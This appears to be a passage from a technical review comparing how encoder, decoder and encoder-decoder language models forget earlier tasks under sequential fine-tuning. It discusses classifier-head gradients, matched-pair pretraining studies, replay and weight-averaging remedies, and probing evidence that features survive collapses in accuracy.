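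In language models, the direction of the class vectors seems to matter more than their length. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410m sequentially on CLINC150 with a linear classifier. The vectors for new classes did not become longer than those for old classes, but the old vectors moved away from where they had been, relative to the features, just after training. Repeatedly subtracting multiples of *h* would have this effect.

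### Label words in a vocabulary head

The derivation also holds when *k* is a word. In GPT-2 or T5, *w*ₖ is the output vector of token *k*, and *h* is the feature vector at the position where the model predicts the next token. The gradient on each token's output vector is again (*p*ₖ − 1[*k* = *y*])*h*. If GPT-2 learns to answer "positive" or "negative" and then trains on news topics, each topic example lowers the score of "positive" in proportion to the probability the model still gives it.

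Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, derived the average size of this push for decoder-only models. For a given context *x*, the first fine-tuning step changes a token's score in proportion to

$$p_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x) - p_{\text{pre}}(y \mid x)$$

which is how often the token follows *x* in the new data minus how often it did in the pretraining data. They then pretrained a small decoder on English and French and fine-tuned it on English alone. It largely stopped producing French in fewer than 100 steps, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only later. In a companion experiment with an artificial grammar, they varied the learning rate. The time until the output changed was proportional to 1/η, as expected from a steady push, while the time until the representations changed was proportional to 1/η²,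 as expected from accumulated random noise in the updates. Both experiments narrowed the training data without adding new tasks, so they show how quickly a vocabulary head can suppress an answer but not how a model would handle a sequence of tasks.

Although the formula is the same, a vocabulary head differs from a new classifier in its starting point. A new classifier usually starts with random weights, while the vector for "positive" comes from pretraining. This matters for the backbone too, because the gradient that reaches *h* is

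$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_k (p_k - 1[k=y])\,w_k$$

The first updates push the backbone in arbitrary directions when *w*ₖ is random, but in directions it already uses to predict words when *w*ₖ is a pretrained word vector. A vocabulary head should therefore disturb the backbone less at the start of each task.

Tasks can also share label words. If one task asks whether a review is positive and the next asks whether two questions mean the same thing, both can use "yes" and "no". The second task then has examples where each old answer is correct, so training on it no longer only lowers the probability of those answers. This is closer to the domain-incremental sequences on which BERT with a shared head forgot little, but the model now has to tell from the input which decision to make.

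A third difference is that many language models, including GPT-2, use one matrix both to turn input words into vectors and to score output words. With these tied weights, lowering the score of "positive" as an answer also slightly changes the vector the model receives when a review contains the word "positive". The rows of BERT's classifier are used only to score labels, so changing one doesn't alter the input vectors.

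Freezing the vocabulary head would protect the word vectors, but training can still make an old answer less likely by changing *h*. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, saw this happen in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that combines an image encoder with a decoder-only language model. They taught it to count objects by updating only its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The model then became more likely to produce number words when describing pictures, and its accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell. Later training on another skill restored some of the lost accuracy, without replay. The bias that builds up in BERT's classifier can therefore build up in a decoder's backbone, which weakens the case that models with vocabulary heads forget much less.

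### The objective and the number of training tokens

Answering in words continues the task that GPT-2 learned in pretraining, so the model may need to change less. The training signal towards the correct answer is proportional to 1 − *p*ᵧ, where *p*ᵧ is the probability the model already gives that answer, so the text format should help when the model already finds the answer likely. If a prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.6, the factor is 0.4, whereas for a new classifier with 150 equally likely classes it starts at 0.993. The text format has no such advantage if the label is an arbitrary code that the model would never have predicted.

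Wu and colleagues' GPT-2 did not have this advantage either, because they gave it a new linear classifier. A better test is to train one model both ways, as researchers have done with the encoder-decoder model BART, comparing a classifier with label generation. A close match could protect earlier tasks but put more of what the model learned in pretraining at risk, since fine-tuning then changes the same next-word predictions that the model uses for everything else.

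The length of the answer also matters. A class label trains the model on one prediction per example, while a hundred-word summary trains it on a hundred or more. Training code often averages the loss over tokens, so a longer answer doesn't necessarily produce a larger update, but the update does depend on many more of the model's predictions. This difference comes from the task more than the architecture, since a decoder that answers only "positive" gets no extra signal.

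In pretraining, however, the amount of training signal depends on the model type. Next-token prediction computes a loss on nearly every token, whereas BERT's masked prediction computes it on about 15%. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) continued training a French version of ModernBERT, a recent encoder-only model, on biomedical text. They first used next-token prediction with a causal mask, which hides later tokens, and then returned to masked prediction. They compared the result with a model trained on the same data with masked prediction throughout.

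The switch left lasting changes in the lowest eight layers, where the two models differed 5 to 44 times as much as two masked-prediction models that differed only in random seed. The changes remained even when the return to masked prediction lasted as long as the detour. They were also useful, since the average score on eight biomedical tasks rose from 58.9 to 61.6. Freezing the lowest layers during the detour lowered the score to 59.3, while freezing the middle layers lowered it only to 61.2. Touchent and de la Clergerie attribute the effect to computing the loss on every token. But their detour also changed the attention mask, so the experiment can't completely separate the two causes.

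They also tried the reverse with Gemma-3, a small decoder-only model, training it on masked prediction and then returning it to next-token prediction. The detour left a measured difference of 26.3% in the model's internal representations, compared with 67.2% for an encoder of similar size. One explanation they suggest is that a loss on every token erases earlier training more thoroughly than a loss on 15% of tokens. If so, decoders should forget more than encoders when both continue pretraining on the same amount of new text. This evidence is weak because the two models came from different families and were trained in different languages, and the researchers call the comparison exploratory.

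### Attention and the feature that the head reads

BERT's classifier uses the vector of a special token at the start of the input, and other encoders often use the average of all the token vectors. Either works because every token can attend to the whole text. In a decoder, only the last token can attend to everything, and pretraining has fitted its vector to predicting the next word rather than summarising the text. A classifier that uses this vector may therefore need larger changes in the backbone, which would increase forgetting. The finding that a frozen encoder often suffices might also not transfer, because a frozen decoder might not produce good enough features.

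*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) gives some support for this. The study froze models trained by next-token prediction and trained a new decoder to reconstruct the input from their embeddings, the vectors that summarise a text. The decoder recovered little of the input, while embeddings from models trained to reproduce their input worked much better. But reconstructing a text requires far more information than choosing its topic, so the result doesn't show that a frozen decoder-only model would classify badly.

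Results from Touchent and de la Clergerie's encoders suggest the opposite. They hid an invented medical fact in a long document and tested whether a probe on the encoder's special token could detect it. Accuracy was 62.2% for the encoder that had gone through a temporary phase of next-token training and 51.6% for the one that had not. The final model could again attend in both directions, so next-token training can evidently improve a summary vector if the model is then allowed to attend to the whole text.

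In a decoder, the attention mask also makes the position of an instruction matter. If the question "Is this review positive?" comes after a review, the decoder computes the review's token vectors without using the question. If the question comes first, it can influence all of those vectors. An encoder can use the question in either position. Placing the instruction first might make a decoder's features for different tasks less alike, which would reduce *h*·*h*′ and therefore interference between tasks. Researchers could test this on a single model by moving the instruction and keeping everything else the same.

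Converting a decoder into an encoder can itself cause forgetting, which makes it harder to use the conversion to isolate the effect of attention. *BidirLM* (2026) reports this in decoder-only models trained on a large amount of new text to attend in both directions. Averaging the original and adapted weights in roughly equal parts recovered much of the lost knowledge, and adding text from several domains helped further. Without such measures, a converted decoder would start a continual-learning experiment having already forgotten some of what it learned in pretraining.

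### Cross-attention

Cross-attention lets the encoder and decoder of a model like T5 take on different roles because, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes, the decoder supplies the queries and the encoder supplies the keys they are matched with. A decoder-only model has no cross-attention, and *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) points out that the model's attention has learned to use only earlier tokens in the same sequence.

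This division between encoder and decoder could confine some of the forgetting to the decoder. If the encoder already represents a review well, learning new labels might mostly change the decoder and leave the encoder useful for old tasks. But the encoder can change as well, because training errors pass back to it through cross-attention.

Freezing one half of T5 during training would test the idea better than putting the original encoder back after the model has learned several tasks. Replacing the encoder afterwards could give a misleading result because the halves of a model adapt to each other. When Touchent and de la Clergerie moved groups of layers from their better encoder into the worse one, no group recovered more than 35% of the difference, and moving the lowest layers even reduced accuracy, although those layers had been necessary during training.

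Cross-attention does not prevent forgetting. *Forget About It* (2025) fine-tuned 3-billion and 11-billion-parameter versions of T0, an instruction-tuned encoder-decoder model based on T5, on a sequence of text-generation tasks. In both versions, the loss on the first task, text simplification, rose as the model learned later tasks.

### Size, pretraining and instruction tuning

The T0 result also shows that a large, instruction-tuned model can forget, though there are reasons to expect both size and instruction tuning to reduce forgetting. A larger model has more dimensions for keeping the features of different tasks separate, and more pretraining can give it features that need less adjustment for each new task. Instruction tuning trains the model on many tasks with descriptions, so the model should get better at using a description to decide which answer to give. But instruction tuning also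 gives the model more abilities to lose, and the T0 experiment was designed to measure the loss of those abilities.

The value of pretraining seems to depend on the task. Zheng and colleagues used Pythia because its developers released checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned checkpoints from step 0 to step 143,000 on task sequences, then trained probes on the features. For sorting user requests, probe accuracy was high after the sequence even for models that started with random weights. Pretraining made a considerable difference for the harder task of identifying how two entities in a sentence are related.

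More pretraining did not always improve the features. Before fine-tuning, probe accuracy on the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, fell between pretraining steps 10,000 and 143,000. Fine-tuning on the tasks eliminated this drop, and models with 410 million parameters or more did not show it. The effect of more pretraining can therefore depend on model size, which makes it harder to adjust for the two after the fact.

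### Encoders and decoders trained on the same data

The best way to isolate the effect of model type is to train an encoder and a decoder that are otherwise identical. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci et al., 2025) did this with Ettin, six pairs of models ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair have the same layers and were trained on the same data, up to 2 trillion tokens, so they differ only in their attention pattern and pretraining objective. The table gives accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the average score on ten generation-style tests, including passage completion and trivia questions.

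| Parameters | MNLI: encoder | MNLI: decoder | Generation: encoder | Generation: decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17M | 79.5 | 77.6 | 35.1 | 36.4 |
| 32M | 83.4 | 80.4 | 36.6 | 38.7 |
| 68M | 87.0 | 83.9 | 39.1 | 41.8 |
| 150M | 89.2 | 85.6 | 42.9 | 46.2 |
| 400M | 91.3 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 53.1 |
| 1B | 91.8 | 89.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 |

Encoders classified better at every size, and the 400-million-parameter encoder beat the 1-billion-parameter decoder. Decoders did better on generation, with a lead that grew to more than eight points. The generation scores warrant some caution because Weller and colleagues generated text from the encoders by adding masked positions to the end and filling them in one at a time. The largest pair was also trained on only a third as much data as the others.

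Switching objectives late did not close the gaps. Weller and colleagues trained each finished model on the opposite objective for another 50 billion tokens, or about a third of that for the largest pair. After switching to masked prediction, the 400-million-parameter decoder scored 87.6 on MNLI, slightly less than before and well below the encoder's 91.3. After switching to next-token prediction, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored 49.1 on generation, below the original decoder's 53.1.

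The switch is also a small continual-learning experiment, since each model learned one objective and then trained on another, although Weller and colleagues did not present it that way. After the switch, the encoders scored 0.7 to 2.4 points lower on MNLI at all six sizes, even though the researchers fine-tuned each model on MNLI before testing it. The decoders lost 1.3 to 6.5 points on generation. These losses don't show which type forgets more, because they come from different tests and the switched decoders may also have had to generate in an unfamiliar way.

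*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters. The main models were each trained on 100 billion tokens. At 610 million parameters, masked prediction beat next-token prediction 87.0 to 83.6 on three sentence-classification tasks and 62.8 to 42.1 on question answering. Next-token prediction was slightly ahead, 92.7 to 92.2, on tasks that label individual words, such as finding names.

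The gap on MNLI was 12.5 points for the 1-billion-parameter models, compared with 1.9 in Ettin. One likely reason is that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues fine-tuned every model with attention in both directions and averaged the token vectors, so the models pretrained on next-token prediction had to adapt to an attention pattern they had never used. This design measures how pretraining affects a model that becomes an encoder, but not the effect of using the last token's vector instead of an average.

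The models pretrained on next-token prediction were also less sensitive to the learning rate during fine-tuning. That could matter in continual learning, where researchers often use one learning rate for a whole sequence of tasks. If that rate suits the decoder but is too high for the encoder, the encoder may forget more for a reason that has little to do with its architecture.

The two studies disagree about switching objectives. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that training with next-token prediction and then masked prediction gave better classifiers than masked prediction alone. Weller and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of data in those experiments, since a loss on every token helps a model learn faster at first. The classification scores fit this explanation. Next-token prediction led masked prediction by 78.6 to 72.5 after 5,000 training steps but trailed it by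 83.5 to 86.4 after 40,000. An advantage for one model type can therefore reverse as pretraining continues.

### Architecture mixed up with size and data

Most comparisons of forgetting use existing models, which differ in size, data and training methods as well as architecture. These other differences can hide the effect of model type. In Weller and colleagues' tests on MNLI, the 150-million-parameter Ettin encoder scored 89.2 and the Ettin decoder of the same size scored 85.6, a gap of 3.6 points. BERT's base version scored 85.4, almost the same as the Ettin decoder, which is somewhat larger and benefited from newer training. A comparison of forgetting between BERT and a recent decoder could similarly understate or overstate the effect of model type.

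No published continual-learning study seems to train a matched pair like Ettin on a sequence of ordinary language tasks. Weyssow and colleagues compared an encoder with a decoder on program code, but this doesn't show what would happen with topics, sentiment or instructions. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) came fairly close with ordinary language in *Stabilizing language models under continual learning via condition-anchored distillation*. They tested a method for reducing forgetting on two kinds of generative model: a masked-diffusion model, which generates text by filling in masked words, and Qwen3, a decoder-only model.

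One method stores prompts from earlier tasks without their answers. Before each new task, a frozen copy of the model answers those prompts, and the model being trained learns to match the copy's probabilities for each word. On four sets of facts, this reduced the masked-diffusion model's final average loss from 2.93 to 1.11, and it also reduced Qwen3's loss. The method therefore helped under both training objectives, at least as measured by loss. But the masked-diffusion model had 219 million parameters, the Qwen3 models had at least 600 million, and they came from different families, so the experiment can't show which objective leads to more forgetting.

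Weller and colleagues have released the Ettin models, their training data and more than 200 checkpoints. A direct test would only require fine-tuning the encoder and decoder in each pair on the same task sequence, with the same kinds of output head and a learning rate chosen separately for each model.

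## Do encoders and decoders forget alike on the same classification tasks?

Encoders and decoders forget in broadly similar ways on the same classification tasks. In 2022, Wu and colleagues trained five pretrained models on the same task sequences. Accuracy collapsed in all of them without a method to reduce forgetting, and they recovered much of it with replay. GPT-2 usually retained less accuracy than BERT, though the gap varied widely between datasets.

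BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT are encoders, GPT-2 is a decoder, and XLNet has features of both. Each model had a linear classifier on top. Four of the models have between 110 and 125 million parameters, while ALBERT has 12 million because it reuses one set of weights in every layer.

CLINC150, the set of user requests, has 100 examples for each of its 150 classes. The number of examples per class varies much more in the other two datasets. MAVEN covers 163 types of event that a sentence can mention, and WebRED covers 243 types of relation between two things named in a sentence. Each task has ten classes, so CLINC150 is split into 15 tasks.

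Wu and colleagues compared sequential fine-tuning and joint training with four methods for reducing forgetting: EWC, experience replay (ER), the replay variant DER++, and HAT (hard attention to the task). HAT learns a mask for each task and protects the units that earlier tasks rely on. It requires the task identity, so they used it only in the task-incremental runs.

### Collapse in all five models

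The table gives final average accuracy on CLINC150 in percent. The last column is task-incremental, and the others are class-incremental.

| Model | Sequential | EWC | ER | DER++ | Joint | Sequential, task known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 15.09 | 12.11 | 82.13 | 86.29 | 95.69 | 51.22 |
| RoBERTa | 14.89 | 11.20 | 83.04 | 83.62 | 96.31 | 50.76 |
| ALBERT | 6.04 | 6.29 | 63.07 | 73.24 | 94.58 | 15.24 |
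| GPT-2 | 9.78 | 9.76 | 74.47 | 83.67 | 95.18 | 32.11 |
| XLNet | 8.53 | 10.20 | 72.22 | 78.67 | 95.64 | 36.51 |

A model that gets the last of 15 tasks entirely right and everything else wrong scores 1/15, or about 6.7%. BERT's 15.09% is equivalent to also getting a little over one of the fourteen earlier tasks right, and GPT-2's 9.78% to about half of one. Both models forgot nearly all of the earlier tasks, and the five-point difference between them is small.

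The same floor is lower on MAVEN and WebRED, at about 6% and 4%, because they have more tasks. Sequential fine-tuning scored between 6.25% and 7.62% on MAVEN and between 3.41% and 5.15% on WebRED, whichever model it started from. These scores are too close to the floor to be used to rank the models.

The task-incremental runs separate the models better. A model that remembers only the last CLINC150 task should score about 16% overall, because guessing among ten classes gives it about 10% on each earlier task. ALBERT scored at that level, GPT-2 twice as high and BERT three times as high. BERT beat GPT-2 by 19 points, more than anywhere else in the study.

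### The ranking of remedies

Both replay methods beat EWC by at least 15 points in all 30 combinations of five models, three datasets and two settings. EWC beat plain sequential fine-tuning in only 10 of the 30, and often did worse. Neither result depends on whether the model is an encoder or a decoder, which is the study's best evidence that a ranking found on BERT can transfer to decoders.

In the class-incremental runs, the better of the two replay methods varied by dataset but not by model. All five models did better with DER++ on CLINC150 and with ER on the other two datasets. Wu and colleagues infer from this that regularisation, which DER++ combines with replay, works less well with uneven classes. Testing only BERT would have identified the better method for GPT-2 on each dataset.

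HAT is less predictable, and its results on one model are a poor guide to its results on another, even of the same type. Compared with sequential fine-tuning, it raised accuracy on all three datasets for ALBERT and XLNet, on two for BERT, on one for RoBERTa and on none for GPT-2. GPT-2's losses ranged from 0.7 to 4.5 points, but BERT lost almost 17 points on CLINC150, so GPT-2's losses are weak evidence of a problem specific to decoders.

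### Did GPT-2 forget more than BERT?

GPT-2 learned CLINC150 almost as well as BERT when it was trained on all the classes together, but it lost more accuracy when the classes arrived in sequence. Without a method to reduce forgetting, GPT-2 kept 10% of its joint-training accuracy and BERT kept 16%. With experience replay, GPT-2 kept 78% and BERT kept 86%. Because the two models' joint-training accuracies are so close, a general weakness at classification doesn't explain the gap.

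GPT-2 scored below BERT in 16 of 18 comparisons, which covered sequential fine-tuning, experience replay (ER) and DER++ on every dataset in both settings. But some of the gaps were small. On WebRED with the task known, ER gave GPT-2 58.26% and BERT 59.86%, about 62 to 63% of each model's joint accuracy. With sequential fine-tuning alone, GPT-2 scored higher than BERT on the same test, at 19.60% against 15.75%.

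Differences among the encoders were larger. ALBERT scored below GPT-2 in all 18 comparisons, and with experience replay on CLINC150 it was 19 points behind BERT, while GPT-2 was 8 behind. The reason may be ALBERT's small size or its shared weights, since any update to those weights changes every layer. Either way, an encoder will not necessarily forget less than a decoder.

Wu and colleagues saw no obvious difference between the models in accuracy or backward transfer when they averaged over the three datasets in the task-incremental setting. They called BERT "still a good option" because it had the highest accuracy.

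### Objective or attention?

Comparing XLNet with BERT and GPT-2 can help separate the effect of GPT-2's pretraining objective from that of its attention pattern. Like GPT-2, XLNet learned to predict tokens one after another, but the order varied during pretraining, so a token's context could include words on both sides. XLNet should forget like BERT if one-sided attention causes GPT-2's extra forgetting, and like GPT-2 if the cause is predicting tokens in sequence.

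The table gives class-incremental accuracy with experience replay, where all the scores are well above the floor.

| Model | CLINC150 | MAVEN | WebRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.13 | 57.06 | 36.11 |
| RoBERTa | 83.04 | 52.35 | 36.24 |
| GPT-2 | 74.47 | 50.17 | 29.77 |
| XLNet | 72.22 | 53.26 | 39.36 |

XLNet was slightly worse than GPT-2 on CLINC150, which suggests that the training objective is the cause. On WebRED it was the best of all the models and almost ten points above GPT-2, which suggests that attention is the cause. On MAVEN it fell between the two larger encoders. Two-sided context may matter more for WebRED, where the model has to relate two things that can appear anywhere in the sentence, than for short user requests. The study didn't test this, and XLNet is a single model whose pretraining data also differs from the others', so its results can't settle the question.

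### How far the comparison reaches

One of BERT's results looks like an error. With experience replay on MAVEN, BERT scored 57.06% when it chose among all the classes but only 39.74% when it was given the task. Giving the task narrows the choice to ten classes, which should help, and it raised each of the other four models' scores by 19 to 22 points. XLNet's score with HAT on MAVEN is also 39.74%, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong cell. If so, BERT's true average is higher than the published one, and its lead over GPT-2 is larger.

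The scores also have no error ranges, so we can't tell whether a gap of one or two points would reappear in a second run. Gaps as large as the one between replay and EWC would.

A more basic limit of this experiment is that it put a classifier on top of GPT-2, and people seldom use decoders that way. Training a decoder on classification alone can also do damage that accuracy doesn't measure. In preliminary experiments for *CLSGen* (2026), a framework for training one model to classify and explain its answers, classification-only training left a large decoder producing mostly meaningless text.

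### Decoders that write the label

Newer studies use larger models and let the decoder generate the class name. These changes alone don't prevent collapse. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an average of 11.07% for sequentially fine-tuned decoders on five classification streams, including CLINC150, compared with 96.38% for joint training.

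Forgetting was much milder when Haque (2025), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, fine-tuned twelve decoders with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four GLUE tasks: sentiment, paraphrase, grammatical acceptability and entailment. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Each of Haque's prompts described the task and listed the permitted answers, such as "positive" or "negative", which makes the set-up closer to task-incremental learning. Kim and colleagues' classification streams were class-incremental, and their prompts listed no options.

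The table shows eight of Haque's models. Learning is the rise from the original model's accuracy on a task to its best accuracy on that task, and forgetting is the drop from that best accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Forgetting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.225 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
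| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.935 | 0.66 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8B) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Orca-2-7b | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.185 | 0.33 |

The last two columns seem to be totals over the four tasks, although the paper doesn't say so. One learning score is 1.12, but accuracy on a single task can't rise by more than 1. For Phi-3.5-mini, learning minus forgetting is 0.28, and a quarter of that is 0.07, exactly the rise in its average accuracy. Most of the other models nearly fit this reading. If the columns are totals, Phi-3.5-mini forgot about half a percentage point per task and Llama-3.1-8B forgot about 15.

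Qwen2.5-14B's learning and forgetting scores imply that its average accuracy fell by about seven points, but the reported average rose by nine. This discrepancy weakens Haque's conclusion that larger models forget more, because Qwen2.5-14B has the highest forgetting score. The conclusion also doesn't account for how much each model had learned. Llama-3.1-8B forgot more than the smaller Llama models partly because it had learned more, and it still ended with higher accuracy.

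These results can't show whether decoders forget less than BERT. Haque tested no encoder and ran no joint training. Guessing would score about 46% on these tasks, so a final average of 54% for Llama-3.2-1B is poor even though its forgetting score is low. The experiment does show how much decoders differ from one another under a single procedure. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports similar variation among four language models and finds that forgetting also depends on the type of task.

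### Is replay still the best remedy?

*Forget About It* includes experiments closer to the early BERT ones. Kleiman and colleagues trained Qwen3 decoders with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on four of the five datasets that de Masson d'Autume and colleagues had used for BERT, leaving out the Yelp reviews. The models generated the label as text, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly.

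The study's own method, SFA, uses no old examples. It keeps a copy *a* of the weights from the start of the current task. At intervals during training, it replaces the working weights θ with a mixture of the two:

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta a + (1-\beta)\theta$$

Training then continues from the mixture. In the 14-billion-parameter runs, mixing happened four times per task, with β at about 0.16. A related method, Lookahead, updates the reference copy after each mixing step instead of holding it fixed for the whole task.

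Those runs froze the base model and trained one small adapter throughout the sequence. Final average accuracy was 79.9% with SFA, 79.6% with Lookahead and 78.6% with replay, which stored 20 examples from each earlier task. SFA beat replay with all three random seeds. In a timing test on one task, SFA took 18.5% less training time than replay. When Kleiman and colleagues trained all the weights of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, replay scored 78.8%, SFA 78.4% and the two together 79.8%.

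Replay therefore still works on decoders that write their labels, but on this sequence it lacks the huge lead it had over EWC in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Like EWC, SFA keeps the model near its earlier weights, but it treats all the weights alike. Its success could mean that large decoders respond better to this kind of constraint, or simply that averaging is a better method than EWC. Running SFA on BERT would help distinguish these explanations. Model size also matters. At 1.7 billion parameters, SFA scored 2.7 points below a method that combines replay with adaptive merging, but at 14 billion it scored one point higher.

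There is also evidence that EWC sometimes helps. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *SuRe*, compare remedies on T5, an encoder-decoder model, using the same four datasets. Sequential fine-tuning averaged 28.5%, EWC 47.9%, replay 76.9% and joint training 80.0%. On a longer sequence of 15 tasks, the corresponding figures were 7.4%, 44.8%, 69.1% and 76.3%. Replay beat EWC, as it had for all five of Wu and colleagues' models, but here EWC did far better than sequential fine-tuning. Hazard and colleagues ran only the replay experiments and took the other figures from an earlier paper, so small differences in training may affect the exact gaps.

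Few recent studies test the same remedy on both an encoder and a decoder. *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026) does, training models to recognise a user's intent in one language after another. The main experiments use XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder. For the decoder test, the researchers cut Llama 2 to 12 layers to match XLM-RoBERTa and trained it to generate the name of the intent. An adapter trained with replay reduced forgetting in both models. The amount of forgetting in the two still isn't directly comparable, because Llama 2's layers are much wider and the output format changed along with the architecture.

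## When accuracy on old tasks collapses, is the knowledge still in the model?

For classification, most of the information a model needs for its old tasks usually survives, in decoders as well as encoders. Pythia-410M, a decoder-only model, classified only 9% of CLINC150's user requests correctly after learning them in 15 successive tasks. A new linear classifier trained on that model's features reached 91%. But a classifier trained on the features of the original Pythia, before any of the tasks, also reached 91%, so the result doesn't show that the model remembered what the tasks had taught it. Much of the evidence on this question needs the same caution.

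### New probes on a sequentially trained BERT

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues restored much of BERT's lost accuracy by replaying 100 old examples after every 10,000 new ones. That seemed too few to teach the old tasks again, so Tao and colleagues tested whether BERT had lost them at all. They trained BERT on the same five datasets without replay, froze it, and trained a new linear probe for each dataset. The probes' average accuracy was 75 to 77%, depending on the order of the datasets. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues had measured 18.4% for a sequentially fine-tuned BERT that kept its original classifier.

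However, these two results measure different abilities. The original classifier had to choose among all 33 classes, while each probe chose only among the classes of its own dataset, so no probe had to tell a news article from a Wikipedia article. Tao and colleagues therefore separate "intra-task forgetting", where the model confuses classes within one task, from "inter-task forgetting", where it confuses one task's texts with another's. They used the probes to show that BERT could still separate the classes within each dataset, and they attribute the collapse in accuracy to confusion between datasets.

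Another test had no competing classes. BERT learned four question-answering datasets in turn, using one shared output layer, with 15,000 training steps on each dataset and no replay. Accuracy on old datasets fell less than in classification, but new probes still did much better than the original output layer. Evidently, an output layer can stop fitting the backbone even when no new labels compete with the old ones.

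Tao and colleagues repeated the classification test on other models, including GPT-2 and BART, an encoder-decoder model. For comparison, they also probed the pretrained model before it had seen any of the datasets and fully fine-tuned a separate model on each dataset. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five datasets. The results after sequential training are also averaged over four task orders.

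| Model | Type | Probe before the sequence | Probe after the sequence | Fine-tuned on each dataset alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | encoder-only | 56.9 | 66.5 | 75.2 |
| BERT-base | encoder-only | 60.7 | 76.0 | 78.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | encoder-only | 63.3 | 77.3 | 79.3 |
| GPT-2 | decoder-only | 69.3 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| BART-base | encoder-decoder | 59.6 | 77.8 | 79.1 |

Probes on a BERT that had never been trained on the datasets already scored 61%, so only about 15 of the 76 points reflect what BERT learned from them. Fine-tuning on each dataset separately adds 18 points, so BERT kept about 84% of the benefit of training. By the same calculation, GPT-2 kept 78%, BART 94% and the tiny BERT only about half. GPT-2's share is the least certain because training improved it by only nine points, so a half-point error would change the share by more than five percentage points. All the shares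 are also slightly too high because the averages include the last dataset each model learned, which it could not have forgotten yet.

These figures fit Tao and colleagues' conclusion that model size contributes to retention and that architecture makes no obvious difference. GPT-2 also did better than BERT before any fine-tuning. This counts against the idea that a frozen decoder gives a classifier poorer features than a frozen encoder, although the two models were pretrained on different data.

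BART is the only encoder-decoder in the main probing studies, and it kept the largest share of the five models in the table. But Tao and colleagues put a classifier on top of it, so the result may not hold for an encoder-decoder that generates its labels as text, as T5 does.

### How features can move and still be useful

If BERT can still separate the old classes, why does its own classifier fail on them? Tao and colleagues looked for the answer in the geometry of the features. They trained BERT on news topics and then on 30,000 Amazon reviews. For each news topic, they found the narrowest cone that contained at least 95% of the feature vectors. A cone with axis *c* contains every vector *x* for which

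$$\frac{x \cdot c}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c \rVert} \ge \delta$$

and a larger δ makes the cone narrower. The position of a text within its topic is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis.

Training on the reviews turned the news vectors towards the region of the review vectors, and the classifier then labelled news articles as reviews. Texts that had been close together mostly stayed close, though. Tao and colleagues identified each text's 25 nearest neighbours of the same topic before the training on reviews, then checked whether the text and those neighbours still had similar positions afterwards. The correlation was 0.74 to 0.84 for three of the topics and 0.51 for the fourth. The topics had moved largely as groups, which is why a new probe could still separate them.

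Replaying old news articles to BERT mostly rotated the articles' feature vectors back towards the classifier's vectors for the news topics, while the classifier's vectors hardly moved.

The mismatch can also start in the classifier. Zheng and colleagues found that in Pythia, the classifier's vectors for old classes drift relative to the features. The drift was larger with a frozen backbone, where only the classifier could have moved. Since either the classifier or the backbone can cause the mismatch, a method that keeps only one of them fixed may not prevent it.

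### Forgetting in BERT's layers

A probe on the last layer can miss damage in earlier layers. Wu and colleagues therefore probed every layer of BERT, using a simpler method that requires no training. For each class, they averaged the layer's vectors for that class's test examples to get a prototype, then assigned each example to the class with the nearest prototype. This slightly inflates the layer's accuracy because each example helps to form the prototype of its own class.

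Forgetting occurred in BERT's middle and top layers, but its features still represented the classes well at the end of the task sequence. The main bottleneck was the classifier, which could no longer recognise the earlier classes.

The choice of probe may explain some of the forgetting they found. Zheng and colleagues compared four kinds of probe on encoders and decoders, and trained linear probes did clearly better than prototypes throughout. One reason is that the feature vectors all point in similar directions, so the prototypes do too, which makes them hard to tell apart. A trained probe can pick out small differences that a prototype ignores. So features can become harder to separate by distance without losing the information that a trained classifier needs.

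### Pythia and GPT-2

Zheng and colleagues extended the probing to decoder-only models, testing two sizes of GPT-2 and five of Pythia, up to 1.4 billion parameters. Their test was stricter than Tao and colleagues' because a single probe, trained on all the tasks together, had to choose among all their classes. It could therefore confuse classes from different tasks as well as classes within a task.

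The table compares the scores of the model's own output after the task sequence with the scores of probes on its backbone before and after the sequence. FewRel has 80 relations between two things named in a sentence, split into eight tasks. The two BERT rows are for finding and classifying names in text, and give F1 instead of accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Own output after the sequence | Probe before | Probe after |
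|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, CLINC150 | 9.26 | 91.05 | 91.08 |
| Pythia-410M, FewRel | 13.43 | 52.18 | 77.39 |
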